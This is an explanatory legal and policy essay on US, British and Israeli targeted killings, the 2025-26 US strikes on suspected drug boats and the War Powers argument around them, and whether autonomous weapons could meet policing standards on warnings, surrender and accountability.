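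In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, a senior defence official said the change could weaken armed groups faster but raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. Hegseth replied to the story, "Correct." According to Human Rights Watch (2026), he also replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. CBS News reported that the administration's new counterterrorism strategy, published in 2026, gives priority to drug cartels as well as Islamist groups.

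According to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), the United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Biden's four years and at least 207 in the first eighteen months of Trump's second term. The rate rose from about one a month to more than eleven. The rules are not the only cause of the increase, because local forces in northern Somalia were fighting the Islamic State's branch there in 2025. On 25 December 2025, American forces also struck two Islamic State sites in Nigeria with that government's consent.

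### How many civilians have died?

In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2016), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published official totals for the first time. It counted 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between January 2009 and the end of 2015 that killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period, in an article that Transcend Media Service republished.

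The lowest estimates of total deaths were close, at 2,436 from the government and 2,753 from the Bureau, but the two disagreed about how many of the dead were civilians. On those lowest estimates, civilians made up about one in 38 deaths by the government's count and about one in seven by the Bureau's.

The US government had intelligence that journalists lacked, and it warned that militants spread false reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism drew on local and foreign reporters, field investigations, court papers and leaked documents. The government could therefore count a man as a combatant on secret evidence when the Bureau had counted him as a civilian because his neighbours said so. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials treated all men of fighting age in a strike zone as combatants unless later evidence showed they were innocent. The Office of the Director of National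 Intelligence denied this in 2016. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the names of the dead.

The effect of the 2013 rules on civilian deaths is also uncertain. In an analysis of strikes in Pakistan published in 2022, Paul Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps credited the near-certainty standard with a large fall in civilian deaths. But the strike that killed Weinstein and Lo Porto caused the first civilian deaths that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had confirmed in Pakistan since 2012, so the good record there began before the rules did. The number of strikes in Pakistan had also been falling since 2010. In Yemen, seven months after Obama signed the Guidance, a drone hit a wedding procession and killed 12 men, and Human Rights Watch concluded that some or all of them were civilians. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding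 United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reports 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. The rules probably helped, but fewer strikes and a change in where they took place may have helped as much.

Later figures are harder to compare. Trump cancelled the yearly public summary in 2019. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, puts civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007 at 91 to 167 in *US Forces in Somalia*. The US defence department acknowledged killing 153 civilians in all its operations in 2025, a figure that excludes people killed in strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputed the department's claim to "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". The Costs of War Project at Brown University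 counted 213 civilians killed in Yemen alone between late 2023 and mid-2025, 208 of them after Trump returned to office (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Crewed aircraft took part in that campaign, so neither total covers drones alone.

The US now releases little information about its strikes in Somalia. In January 2024 US Africa Command announced that a strike had killed six members of the armed group al-Shabaab and no civilians. *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) found that by March 2025 the command was saying only that a strike had killed enemy combatants. Loucks, who used to oversee counter-terrorism aid at the State Department, notes that the government demands more evidence from grant recipients than it does for airstrikes. He argues that nobody outside the Pentagon can judge whether the strikes are lawful, but he does not claim they are unlawful.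 The detailed announcements stopped just as the looser rules took effect, so they cannot show whether those rules have led to more deaths.

### Britain and the killing of Reyaad Khan

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. The strike also killed two other members of the group, one of them British. Parliament had voted against military action in Syria in 2013 and did not approve strikes there until December 2015.

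Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that Khan had been directing plots to attack Britain. He said that Syria had no government Britain could work with to stop Khan, and that nothing suggested Khan would ever leave Syria. These claims closely match the tests in the 2013 Guidance. Cameron added that the strike was not part of the coalition's campaign against Islamic State. Yet Britain's letter to the UN Security Council relied on the defence of Iraq, which was the purpose of that campaign, as well as on Britain's own defence.

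Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in 2016 to the government's view that the law of war would govern a strike even outside an armed conflict. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which saw the secret intelligence, agreed in 2017 that Khan had been a very serious threat. But the committee could not assess whether ministers had weighed that threat properly, because the government refused to show it the papers on which they had based their decision.

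In January 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out when Britain considers an attack imminent. His factors included the probability and likely scale of the attack, whether it was part of a continuing pattern, and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. He was describing the law on when a state may use force on another's territory, and did not address whether police could have shot a man in Khan's position. Under the policing rules they almost certainly could not have, unless he was about to set an attack in motion.

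### Israel

Israel has openly acknowledged targeted killing since November 2000. In early 2002 the army's chief lawyer, Menachem Finkelstein, set out conditions for it similar to those in the 2013 Guidance. Israel first had to ask the Palestinian Authority to arrest the suspect, its own soldiers had to be unable to arrest him, and the killing had to be meant to prevent a future attack, not to take revenge. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court made the preference for arrest a legal duty in occupied territory, which no American court has done.

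Many bystanders still died. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem counted more than 380 Palestinians killed in such operations between 2000 and 2008, of whom about 230 were the intended targets. Israeli practice in Gaza since October 2023 has been even further from policing. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the army had routinely bombed low-ranking fighters in their homes at night, with their families present. The army denied having such a policy and said it weighed each attack individually.

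### Soleimani and the meaning of "imminent"

Unlike all of these, the American strike on Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 targeted a serving general of a state. President Trump said at first that Soleimani had been planning "imminent" attacks. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, then admitted that the government did not know precisely when or where they would happen. The attorney general, William Barr, called imminence "something of a red herring". In February the White House told Congress that the strike was a response to a series of attacks and was meant to deter new ones. The Justice Department's written opinion on the strike, which the ACLU (2023) obtained through a lawsuit, is dated 10 March, more than two months after Soleimani's death.

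That July, Agnès Callamard reported to the Human Rights Council that the United States had offered no evidence of a specific imminent attack by Soleimani that made immediate action necessary. She concluded that, on the evidence provided, the strike broke the UN Charter and was an arbitrary killing under human rights law. She described it as the first known case in which a state had claimed self-defence for killing another state's official on the territory of a third, and feared that other governments would copy it.

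Callamard applied human rights law, but the missile may itself have created an armed conflict, which would bring in the laws of war. One argument for her choice is that a government should not gain wartime permission to kill through the act that needs permission. Few lawyers are comfortable with either answer. But her finding on evidence would count against the United States under almost any standard that uses the word "imminent", including the one in its own 2013 rules.

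Other governments divided roughly along political lines. Iraq complained to the Security Council that the strike had breached its sovereignty, and Russia and China condemned it. Britain's foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, said the United States had a right to defend itself.

### Has this practice made law?

If states had limited their drone strikes in this way for long enough, believing that the law required it, the limits could have become binding custom. The American record is poor evidence of such a belief, because the rules are worded as one would expect from a government that wanted to keep its legal freedom. Under the 2013 Guidance, the United States preferred capture "as a matter of policy". The 2017 rules described American restraint as often exceeding what the law of war requires. Both documents stated that they created no enforceable rights, and Trump replaced the 2022 rules without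 needing to repeal or renounce any law.

Other evidence suggests that the law requires states to apply policing standards to drone strikes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in Nicaragua v. United States, that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule confirms it. When officials say that a man posed an imminent threat and that nobody could arrest him, they use the language of the policing exceptions. On this view their excuses are evidence of law, even if they are bad excuses. Israel's judges treated the preference for arrest as an obligation. In 2014 the Human Rights Council urged states to ensure that drone strikes comply with human rights law as well as the law of war, although the United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution. The same year, the European Parliament called on EU members to oppose and ban extrajudicial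 targeted killings.

This argument supports only a limited conclusion. American officials nearly always also claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict, so their talk of imminence can be read as political rhetoric or as a claim about the UN Charter. The resolutions affirm that human rights law applies but do not settle what it requires when the target is a fighter in a war. They are better evidence that most states reject unrestricted drone strikes than that states accept a duty to capture.

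State practice could also be moving the law in the opposite direction, towards a broad right to strike members of armed groups abroad. The United States, Britain and Israel have made legal arguments for such a right, and Australia's attorney general, George Brandis, endorsed Britain's test of imminence in 2017. But Pakistan protested against American strikes for years, despite signs that its own officials had privately agreed to some of them, and a Pakistani high court declared the strikes illegal in 2013. Mexico and Brazil have objected at the UN to the broad reading of self-defence. In the Ramstein case, Germany's Constitutional Court called the American interpretation tenable but did not adopt it.

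Most governments have said nothing about most strikes. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and drafts international law, concluded in 2018 that silence counts as acceptance only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Secrecy makes both conditions hard to meet. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, February 2026) collected reports of new American drone strikes on al-Qaeda in Yemen, where the practice began, while American officials denied that there had been any.

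## What did the United States claim about its strikes on suspected drug boats?

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a small boat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people on board, whom the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs from Venezuela. They have since attacked dozens more boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, in a campaign the administration calls Operation Southern Spear. WOLA (2025), a research and advocacy group in Washington, started a running tally that year, which had reached 249 deaths in 70 strikes by 30 November 2026. Other counts differ slightly. CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) gave 231 deaths in 69 strikes in September 2026. The campaign was most intense in its first months. The Intercept (2026) reports 44 declared deaths in October 2025 and attacks on 14 boats that December, while WOLA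 recorded only three strikes in October and November 2026.

According to a senior official, the military mostly used drones launched from naval ships. People directed the drones, and WOLA lists who ordered each of the first 60 strikes: General Francis Donovan, who heads the US military's Southern Command for Latin America, ordered 27, President Trump 19 and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth 14. Military officials have said that the strikes harmed no American service members, according to CNN's *A Timeline Of U.S. Strikes On Boats That Have Killed 117* (2026). The campaign is therefore evidence about what a state does when its own people face no risk, not about autonomous weapons.

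The United States used to stop suspected drug boats without killing the crews. WOLA (2026) contrasts the strikes with more than 40 years of this earlier practice. Coast Guard teams, often working from navy ships, chased suspected smugglers, boarded their boats and seized the cargo. If a boat would not stop, a marksman in a helicopter could fire warning shots and then shoot out its engines. Many of the crews later stood trial in American courts.

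### The survivors

The first attack on 2 September left two men alive on the wreckage. American forces attacked again and killed them. Officials confirmed the second attack about three months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, had acted lawfully to ensure the boat was destroyed. Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, saw two men trying to turn the boat back over and stay in the fight. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saw two people in distress with no means of moving.

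The law of war protects wounded and shipwrecked people as long as they refrain from hostile acts. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Trying to right a wrecked boat is hardly a hostile act, so the second attack looks unlawful even if the United States really was at war.

When the toll reached 199, CBS News' *Death toll from U.S. boat strikes on alleged drug boats climbs* reported that at least 22 of the dead had survived a first strike and then died in another strike or at sea. Southern Command says it notifies the Coast Guard of any survivors.

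In October 2025 the US Navy picked up two survivors of a strike and sent them back to their own countries. This is hard to reconcile with either the law of war or the law that governs policing. An army at war would normally hold captured fighters to keep them from fighting again, and police would normally hold suspected smugglers for trial. The United States did neither, although it had treated these men as dangerous enough to kill.

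### An armed conflict with cartels

The administration told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels it did not name. This is the legal term for a war against an armed group. If the United States is in such a conflict, wartime targeting rules apply, and its forces may kill members of the cartels' armed wings without trying to arrest them.

The full argument is in a classified opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions generally bind the rest of the government. The ACLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the opinion, collects descriptions by people who have read it. Himes said it was 48 or 49 pages long. By his account, it addresses the usual tests for an armed conflict, and the administration thought it important that the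 cartels be terrorists, for whom violence is "the end in and of itself". That is presumably because a group that uses violence to protect a business looks like organised crime, which is a matter for the police.

Some cartels are probably organised enough to be a party to an armed conflict. The US government would find it much harder to show that the violence is intense or prolonged enough. Cartels kill many people in Latin America, but mostly rivals, officials and local residents, and selling cocaine to willing buyers is not armed violence against the United States. The known violence at sea has come from the American side. Even if a state's own missiles counted towards the test, they could not justify its first strike.

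Even in a real war with a cartel, the United States could lawfully target smugglers only if they were fighters or civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and steering a boat full of cocaine does not make someone either. Michael Schmitt and colleagues argued on Just Security in December 2025 that the crews, the drugs and the boats were all unlawful targets. Schmitt's agreement with the human rights groups matters because he usually defends the freedom that the law of war leaves to soldiers, and he rejects any duty to wound or capture enemy fighters rather than kill them.

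A spokesperson for Southern Command has called the strikes "deliberate, lawful, and precise", Common Dreams reported. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, condemned them on 31 October 2025. His office applied the policing rules in a statement published by UNOG, *UN Human Rights Spokesperson Ravina Shamdasani on US attacks*. It said that states have long agreed that drug trafficking is a matter for law enforcement, and that on the little information available, nobody on the boats seemed to pose an imminent threat to life. Türk urged the United States to intercept the boats, detain the suspects and investigate the killings.

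### "Hostilities" without danger

The government's second claim concerns American law. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report this to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it. On 4 September 2025, Trump reported the first strike to Congress, so the 60 days ended on 3 November.

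Shortly before that date, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* that the Resolution is about putting American service members in harm's way, and that the drones came from ships "too far away for the crews of the targeted vessels to endanger American personnel".

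Earlier presidents had not usually read the law this way. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists attacks launched from a safe distance that presidents reported to Congress as hostilities, including Bill Clinton's cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. It also points out that Congress is unlikely to have meant to exclude air strikes, since it wrote the Resolution partly in anger at Nixon's bombing of Cambodia.

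But there was one important precedent. In 2011 the Obama administration kept taking part in NATO's air campaign in Libya after the 60 days had passed. Harold Koh, the State Department lawyer who had defended drone strikes the year before, explained why to a Senate committee on 28 June. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, began with a 1975 letter in which government lawyers had defined hostilities as active exchanges of fire between American and enemy units. He then relied on four features of the operation:

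- The mission was limited. American forces mostly supported NATO allies, under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. None had died, and there was no threat of significant casualties.
- The risk of escalation was limited, since there were no American ground troops.
- The military means were limited. Most American flights were for intelligence and refuelling, and American strikes were few.

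Koh argued that the Congress of 1973 was "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces" and with the danger of a war it could not end. He denied that his theory was indifferent to the deaths of foreigners, and said the answer might have been different if any of the four features had been missing. As an example of a larger operation, he cited Kosovo, the war Kahn had called riskless. NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties there, and Yugoslav forces fired more than 700 missiles at its aircraft.

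Only the second of Koh's features, the limited risk to American forces, clearly fits the boat strikes. The United States acted alone and without a Security Council mandate, and the strikes were the main part of the operation, not support for someone else's. As for escalation, American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, two months after officials had made the argument. Judging by officials' public statements, the administration kept the factor about American safety and dropped the other three. Koh's testimony does not support relying on that factor alone, although it made doing so easier by treating the safety of American forces as a reason.

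Many in Congress rejected even Koh's narrower version of the argument. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the Libyan operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities. Several Republican senators wrote the same to Obama. The Office of Legal Counsel had also disagreed with the position Obama adopted.

Critics of the boat strikes say that the government cannot claim to be in an armed conflict while denying that there are hostilities. The government also took both positions in 2011, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) observed at the time. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, Koh (2011) replied that lawyers had not generally used the law-of-war meaning of "hostilities" to interpret the War Powers Resolution. That answer is reasonable in principle, because a word can mean different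 things in two laws with different purposes. But the House committee's 1973 report explains that the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered the second term somewhat broader. Koh objected that the report never clearly defined either term. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh was struggling on this point, and the 2025 version of the argument is weaker than Koh's.

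Kahn thought that an attacker who cannot be hurt should follow stricter rules, but the United States cited its own forces' safety as a reason that a limit did not apply. These positions don't directly contradict each other, because Kahn was writing about the people under attack, while the Resolution divides power between Congress and the president. But under the two American claims together, the crews lose the protection of the policing rules even though they cannot hit back, and Congress need not vote because they cannot. A limit on war that depends on danger to a country's own soldiers becomes weaker as weapons keep those soldiers safer, and autonomous weapons would weaken it further. Walzer feared that cheap and safe weapons would tempt presidents to use them more often, and this reading of the Resolution would remove one obstacle to doing so.

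### The first strike under the policing rules

Gaggioli's five tests can be applied to the strike of 2 September 2025 without counting the second attack.

Public laws allow the Coast Guard to stop and search boats on the high seas and arrest their crews. The administration has kept secret its legal basis for killing them.

The principle of precaution requires planners to reduce the chance that anyone will have to die, but this strike was planned to kill. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the next day that the military had blown up the boat on the president's orders instead of intercepting it, which comes close to admitting that the military could have intercepted it.

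The strike also fails the necessity test. A helicopter marksman could have tried to disable the engines, or the drone could have followed the boat until a ship arrived. The New York Times reported that the boat had already turned around, apparently because the crew had noticed an aircraft. A Coast Guard team boarding the boat might have had to fire in self-defence, but the drone's operators could not claim to be defending themselves.

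The government's strongest argument concerns proportionality. Drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and Trump has defended the strikes as a way to prevent overdoses. The policing rules allow officers to shoot to prevent a crime that gravely threatens life. But any deaths from a boat's cargo would have come weeks later, after many other people had sold, bought and taken the drugs, and seizing the cargo would have prevented just as many deaths. AP's *Death toll 211* (2026) reports that the fentanyl behind many fatal overdoses typically enters the United States by land from Mexico.

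Accountability requires an effective and independent investigation. The Pentagon published a short, edited video, and in June 2026 senators were still demanding unedited footage of the strikes. The Intercept (2025) reported that the classified opinion also includes a promise of legal immunity for the personnel involved, which would make prosecution very unlikely whatever an investigation found.

Failing any one of these tests would make the killings unlawful under the policing rules. The strike is also hard to reconcile with the preference for capture in the 2017 rules, which Trump had restored that January. The United States killed the crews of boats accused of carrying drugs, but four months after the strike it showed that it could carry out a dangerous arrest. It seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges.

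### Congress and the courts

Congress has not stopped the campaign. In the autumn of 2025, the Senate voted down a resolution to end it. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator who read the classified opinion, said its theory of when a president may go to war alone was "completely contrary to the Constitution". Lawmakers from both parties did agree to withhold a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over overdue reports and unedited video.

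The government has replied that it has been unusually open. According to a court filing by the ACLU (2026), Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, told a senator in July 2026 that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had explained the opinion to members several times, which he called "extraordinarily transparent and unprecedented". Charles Young, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Senate that the Obama administration had also kept the legal basis for its strikes from Congress for years. Obama's rules did stay secret until 2016, but that is a poor reason for secrecy now.

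The ACLU and two other groups sued to obtain the opinion in December 2025. On 30 September 2026 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered the government to show it to him, as Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'* (2026) reported. On 27 October he ruled on the government's request to reconsider, and the government was still filing papers on 18 November, according to the docket in ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. The case is about whether the public may read the opinion, so an ACLU victory would not make any strike unlawful.

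Other cases concern the killings and injuries themselves. In January 2026 the families of two Trinidadian men who died in a strike the previous October sued the government in Massachusetts and called the attack a war crime. In November a group of fishermen sued over what they say was an attack by American drones near the Galápagos Islands (O'Brien, 2026, *Fishermen hit with drone strike near Galapagos sue U.S*). According to *The Fishermen Who Survived Trump's Boat War Are Taking Him to Court* (Sellers, 2026), Ecuador's coast guard had boarded their boat on 17 March, searched it and found no drugs. The fishermen's account remains an allegation. If it is true, the attackers failed to recognize that the boat carried no drugs, which a routine inspection had established.

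The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman who died in a strike in September 2025, petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that December. The Commission's *Alejandre* decision against Cuba also concerned killings outside any state's territory, so Carranza's death at sea should not by itself defeat the claim. The United States regards the Commission's findings as non-binding recommendations.

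## What would policing rules demand of an autonomous weapon?

The first strike by the drones that killed the boat crews broke the policing rules, even though people directed the drones. An autonomous weapon would have to satisfy the same rules without a person deciding on each shot.

Armed sentries at borders have come closest to this. Philip Alston described two of them in a 2010 report to the UN General Assembly, collected in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a selection of his and Christof Heyns's UN reports. One was a system of remote-controlled machine guns that Israel had mounted on watchtowers every few hundred yards along its border with Gaza. Sensors picked out a possible target, and a soldier in a command centre tracked it and fired. Soldiers had shot dozens of people this way. In March 2010, one of these guns killed one person and injured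 four, and news reports left it unclear whether the victims were farmers or gunmen.

South Korea tested a gun tower, the SGR-1, in the zone that separates it from North Korea. It detected intruders by heat and movement, and its operators could speak to them through the tower before deciding whether to fire. According to press reports, it could also fire without an operator. In that mode, the tower would have to do everything the policing rules require of a guard.

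### Is this person about to kill somebody?

The policing rules depend on a person's own conduct and on imminent danger, so a machine would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, and a man carrying his rifle home from one about to use it. In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns wrote that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances, including that person's intentions. He told states in Geneva the same year that it was very difficult to imagine a machine establishing this with enough certainty to justify deadly force.

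Heyns was judging the software of 2014. Some drones in Ukraine now use image recognition to stay on a target that an operator has chosen, even after jamming cuts the radio link. That is much simpler than judging what a person is about to do. But general-purpose AI models can now describe from video what somebody is doing and suggest why, so software can make some use of context. It is unclear how often such a model would be wrong about a hooded man in a grainy thermal image, and armies publish very little about the error rates of their systems.

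When real attackers are rare, even accurate software will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people walk up to a fence in a year, and one of them means to kill a guard. Software that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly would probably flag him, along with about 100 harmless people, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be right. A human guard with the same error rate would do no better. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the response were a spotlight or a question, but disastrous if the system opened fire each time.

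Machines have a better prospect of judging imminence. An officer needs time to see a gun, understand what is happening and pull the trigger, and one who fears being too late may fire too early. A machine reacts much faster, so it could wait until someone was raising a weapon to aim. Heyns gives the example of a hostage-taker who shows himself for a split second, too briefly for a human sniper to respond. Speed helps only if the machine has correctly distinguished the hostage-taker from the hostage.

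### Warnings and milder force

A machine can easily play a warning through a loudspeaker, but it is harder for it to tell whether anyone has understood. Heyns's 2014 report mentions a German system that releases tear gas if intruders ignore a warning and go further into a restricted area. The same design with a gun would break the policing rules, because a man who keeps walking has trespassed but has not threatened anyone's life. He may not have understood the warning because he is deaf or drunk, or doesn't speak the language.

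The rules also expect police to carry equipment that lets them use less force. A robot armed only with a machine gun does not meet this expectation. Makers could add less harmful weapons, since companies were already advertising drones and robots with pepper spray, rubber bullets and electric darts when Heyns wrote. But he pointed out that unmanned systems generally do not allow capture. He also said, according to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, that a remotely controlled machine "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", which includes helping people who need it.

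American police first killed a man with a robot in Dallas in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five officers and was holding out in a college building. After about two hours of negotiation, officers attached roughly a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options would have put his officers in grave danger. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge anyone.

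Johnson had threatened to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs, so the police could argue that he was still a grave threat. But they had cornered him, and most of the danger to them would have come from storming the building. A robot that can deliver a bomb can also deliver tear gas, or watch the corridor while negotiators keep talking, so having one removed much of the reason to hurry. An officer decided when to detonate the explosive, so the case involves force without risk but not autonomy.

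On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted eight to three to let police kill with remote-controlled robots when lives were in imminent danger. A senior officer would have had to consider the alternatives before approving it. The police said they would fit the robots with explosives and had no plans for guns. The board reversed itself a week later, after protests. As written, the policy came quite close to the policing standard of last resort, which suggests that at least some opponents objected to the machine rather than the threshold for using it.

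### Surrender and when to stop

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought an army may use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if little time passes between launch and impact, since a shell in flight cannot recognise surrender either. This justification weakens the longer a weapon searches for targets by itself, because people have more time to surrender, and it does not apply to a sentry weapon that stays at its post for weeks. Brehm notes in *Targeting people* (2019) that in war the duty to verify targets includes checking that they have not surrendered.

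People have surrendered to machines in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked Russian positions in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and ground robots. Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, reported the brigade's claim that this was the first such surrender in history. As a robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians held out a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender. A drone's camera picked up the message, and aerial drones then guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the number of prisoners at 17 and added that the robot had broadcast the words "Surrender or die". That was at least a warning, but the Ukrainians had already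 fired a rocket.

In January 2026 three Russians surrendered to an armed ground robot near Lyman. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* calls this probably the first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, which overlooks or discounts the brigade's earlier claim. It also reports Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov's statement that more than 100 Russian soldiers had surrendered to unmanned systems that winter. Most of these figures come from the Ukrainian side, and in one case from the company that makes the robot. President Zelenskyy said that ground robots carried out 22,000 missions in three months, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* could not determine which ended in surrender. After another robot assault, the soldiers who went in found only Russian corpses.

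Headlines have exaggerated how autonomous these machines are. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) and Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* both call the Lyman robot an AI robot. But Litnarovych's article says that it was remotely operated, so a person saw the three men and chose not to fire. The captures are good evidence against Heyns's remark that unmanned systems do not generally allow capture, but they are not evidence that software can accept a surrender alone. Software in 2026 can read a handwritten sign in Russian, but to take those prisoners an autonomous weapon would also have had to work out why a man in a ruined dugout was holding one up, a situation its makers may never have thought of.

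Policing rules would require the weapon to stop firing once its target is disabled. The soldiers in Gibraltar had learned to keep firing until their target was dead, but makers could program a machine to check again after every round. It would need to tell whether a man who has fallen is disabled or crawling towards his rifle, and Heyns doubted in 2013 that robots could do this. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack, as many drones in Ukraine do, can stop only before impact. The rules also require medical help for anyone injured as soon as possible. A robot could call an ambulance, but most could do little else.

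### A record for investigators

Investigation should be the easiest demand to meet, because a machine with a camera can save all its footage. Yet Alston reported in 2010 that some unmanned systems kept no archive, and said that any armed machine must make investigation easier. Heyns proposed in 2013 that states should have to install recording devices and review the footage of every lethal use, whatever the status of the person killed.

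The dispute over video of the boat strikes shows that a recording is of little use if the government withholds it. With an autonomous weapon, investigators would also need the version of the software, its settings, the sensor data and the orders of whoever switched it on. Video shows what was in front of the camera but not why the software treated the man as a threat. Some AI models can state a reason, but it may not match the process that led to the shot.

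Investigators must also be able to identify who is responsible. Heyns listed programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon, and political leaders as candidates. A commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known it was coming and did nothing, but he may not understand the software well enough to foresee what the weapon will do. Heyns suggested, among other things, assigning responsibility before the weapon goes into use. That would at least stop officials from blaming each other or the machine, though it might put the whole blame on a junior officer who had no say in buying the weapon.

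### Ronald Arkin's case for patient machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines could eventually follow the rules better than soldiers do. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the control software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war or the force's own rules of engagement. His best-known argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can come closer, look again and, as Schmitt and Thurnher also suggested, fire only after someone has shot at it.

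Arkin also points to how people behave under stress. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Surgeon General, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to needlessly damaging or destroying property. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels. The survey supports Arkin's view that fear and anger cause harm in war, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a machine would make in the same conditions.

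Arkin's argument applies even better to policing than to war. Many police killings rest on an officer's fear for his own life, a reason that cannot apply to a machine. Heyns went further than Arkin, saying that police may use intentional deadly force only to protect human life, never an object such as a machine. Arkin's robot may return fire in war, but under Heyns's reading of the policing rules, a robot may shoot back only if a person is in danger.

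A robot can wait safely before firing, but waiting may endanger other people. If a man with an explosive vest is running towards a queue, each extra second of checking increases the danger to the people in it. Alston also warned in 2010 that designers might not build in advantages such as the ability to wait, and an army that buys a machine to hold ground has reasons to program it to fire early. The cost of losing the robot is less of a reason to fire early than it once was. In the summer of 2025, a single Ukrainian robot held an intersection for 45 days against repeated Russian attacks. A remote operator controlled its heavy machine gun, and drones overhead found targets. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the price of such a vehicle at between $10,000 and $30,000, so a commander could afford to lose one to avoid killing the wrong person.

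### If it need not kill, may it?

Nathan Wood, whose work with Umbrello would extend the protection of Article 41 to soldiers facing far superior machines, turns Arkin's argument around in *The Problem with Killer Robots*. He accepts everything that defenders of autonomous weapons say about them: the machines aim better than people, think faster, feel no anger and can safely take risks. But armies win by putting enemy soldiers out of action, he argues, and they can do that without killing them. A machine this capable could aim at a knee, so it would have little need to kill, and needless killing is wrong.

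He also argues that the legal rule against weapons that cause superfluous injury applies to the design of autonomous weapons, because they are weapons and not soldiers. No rule requires a soldier to aim at the legs, but if makers could build a machine that disables people as effectively as one that kills them, a machine designed to kill would break the rule on superfluous injury. He thinks insurgents have an even stronger claim. Like Gross, he holds that a state that treats fighters as criminals has to try to arrest them, so it may not send a machine to kill them on sight.

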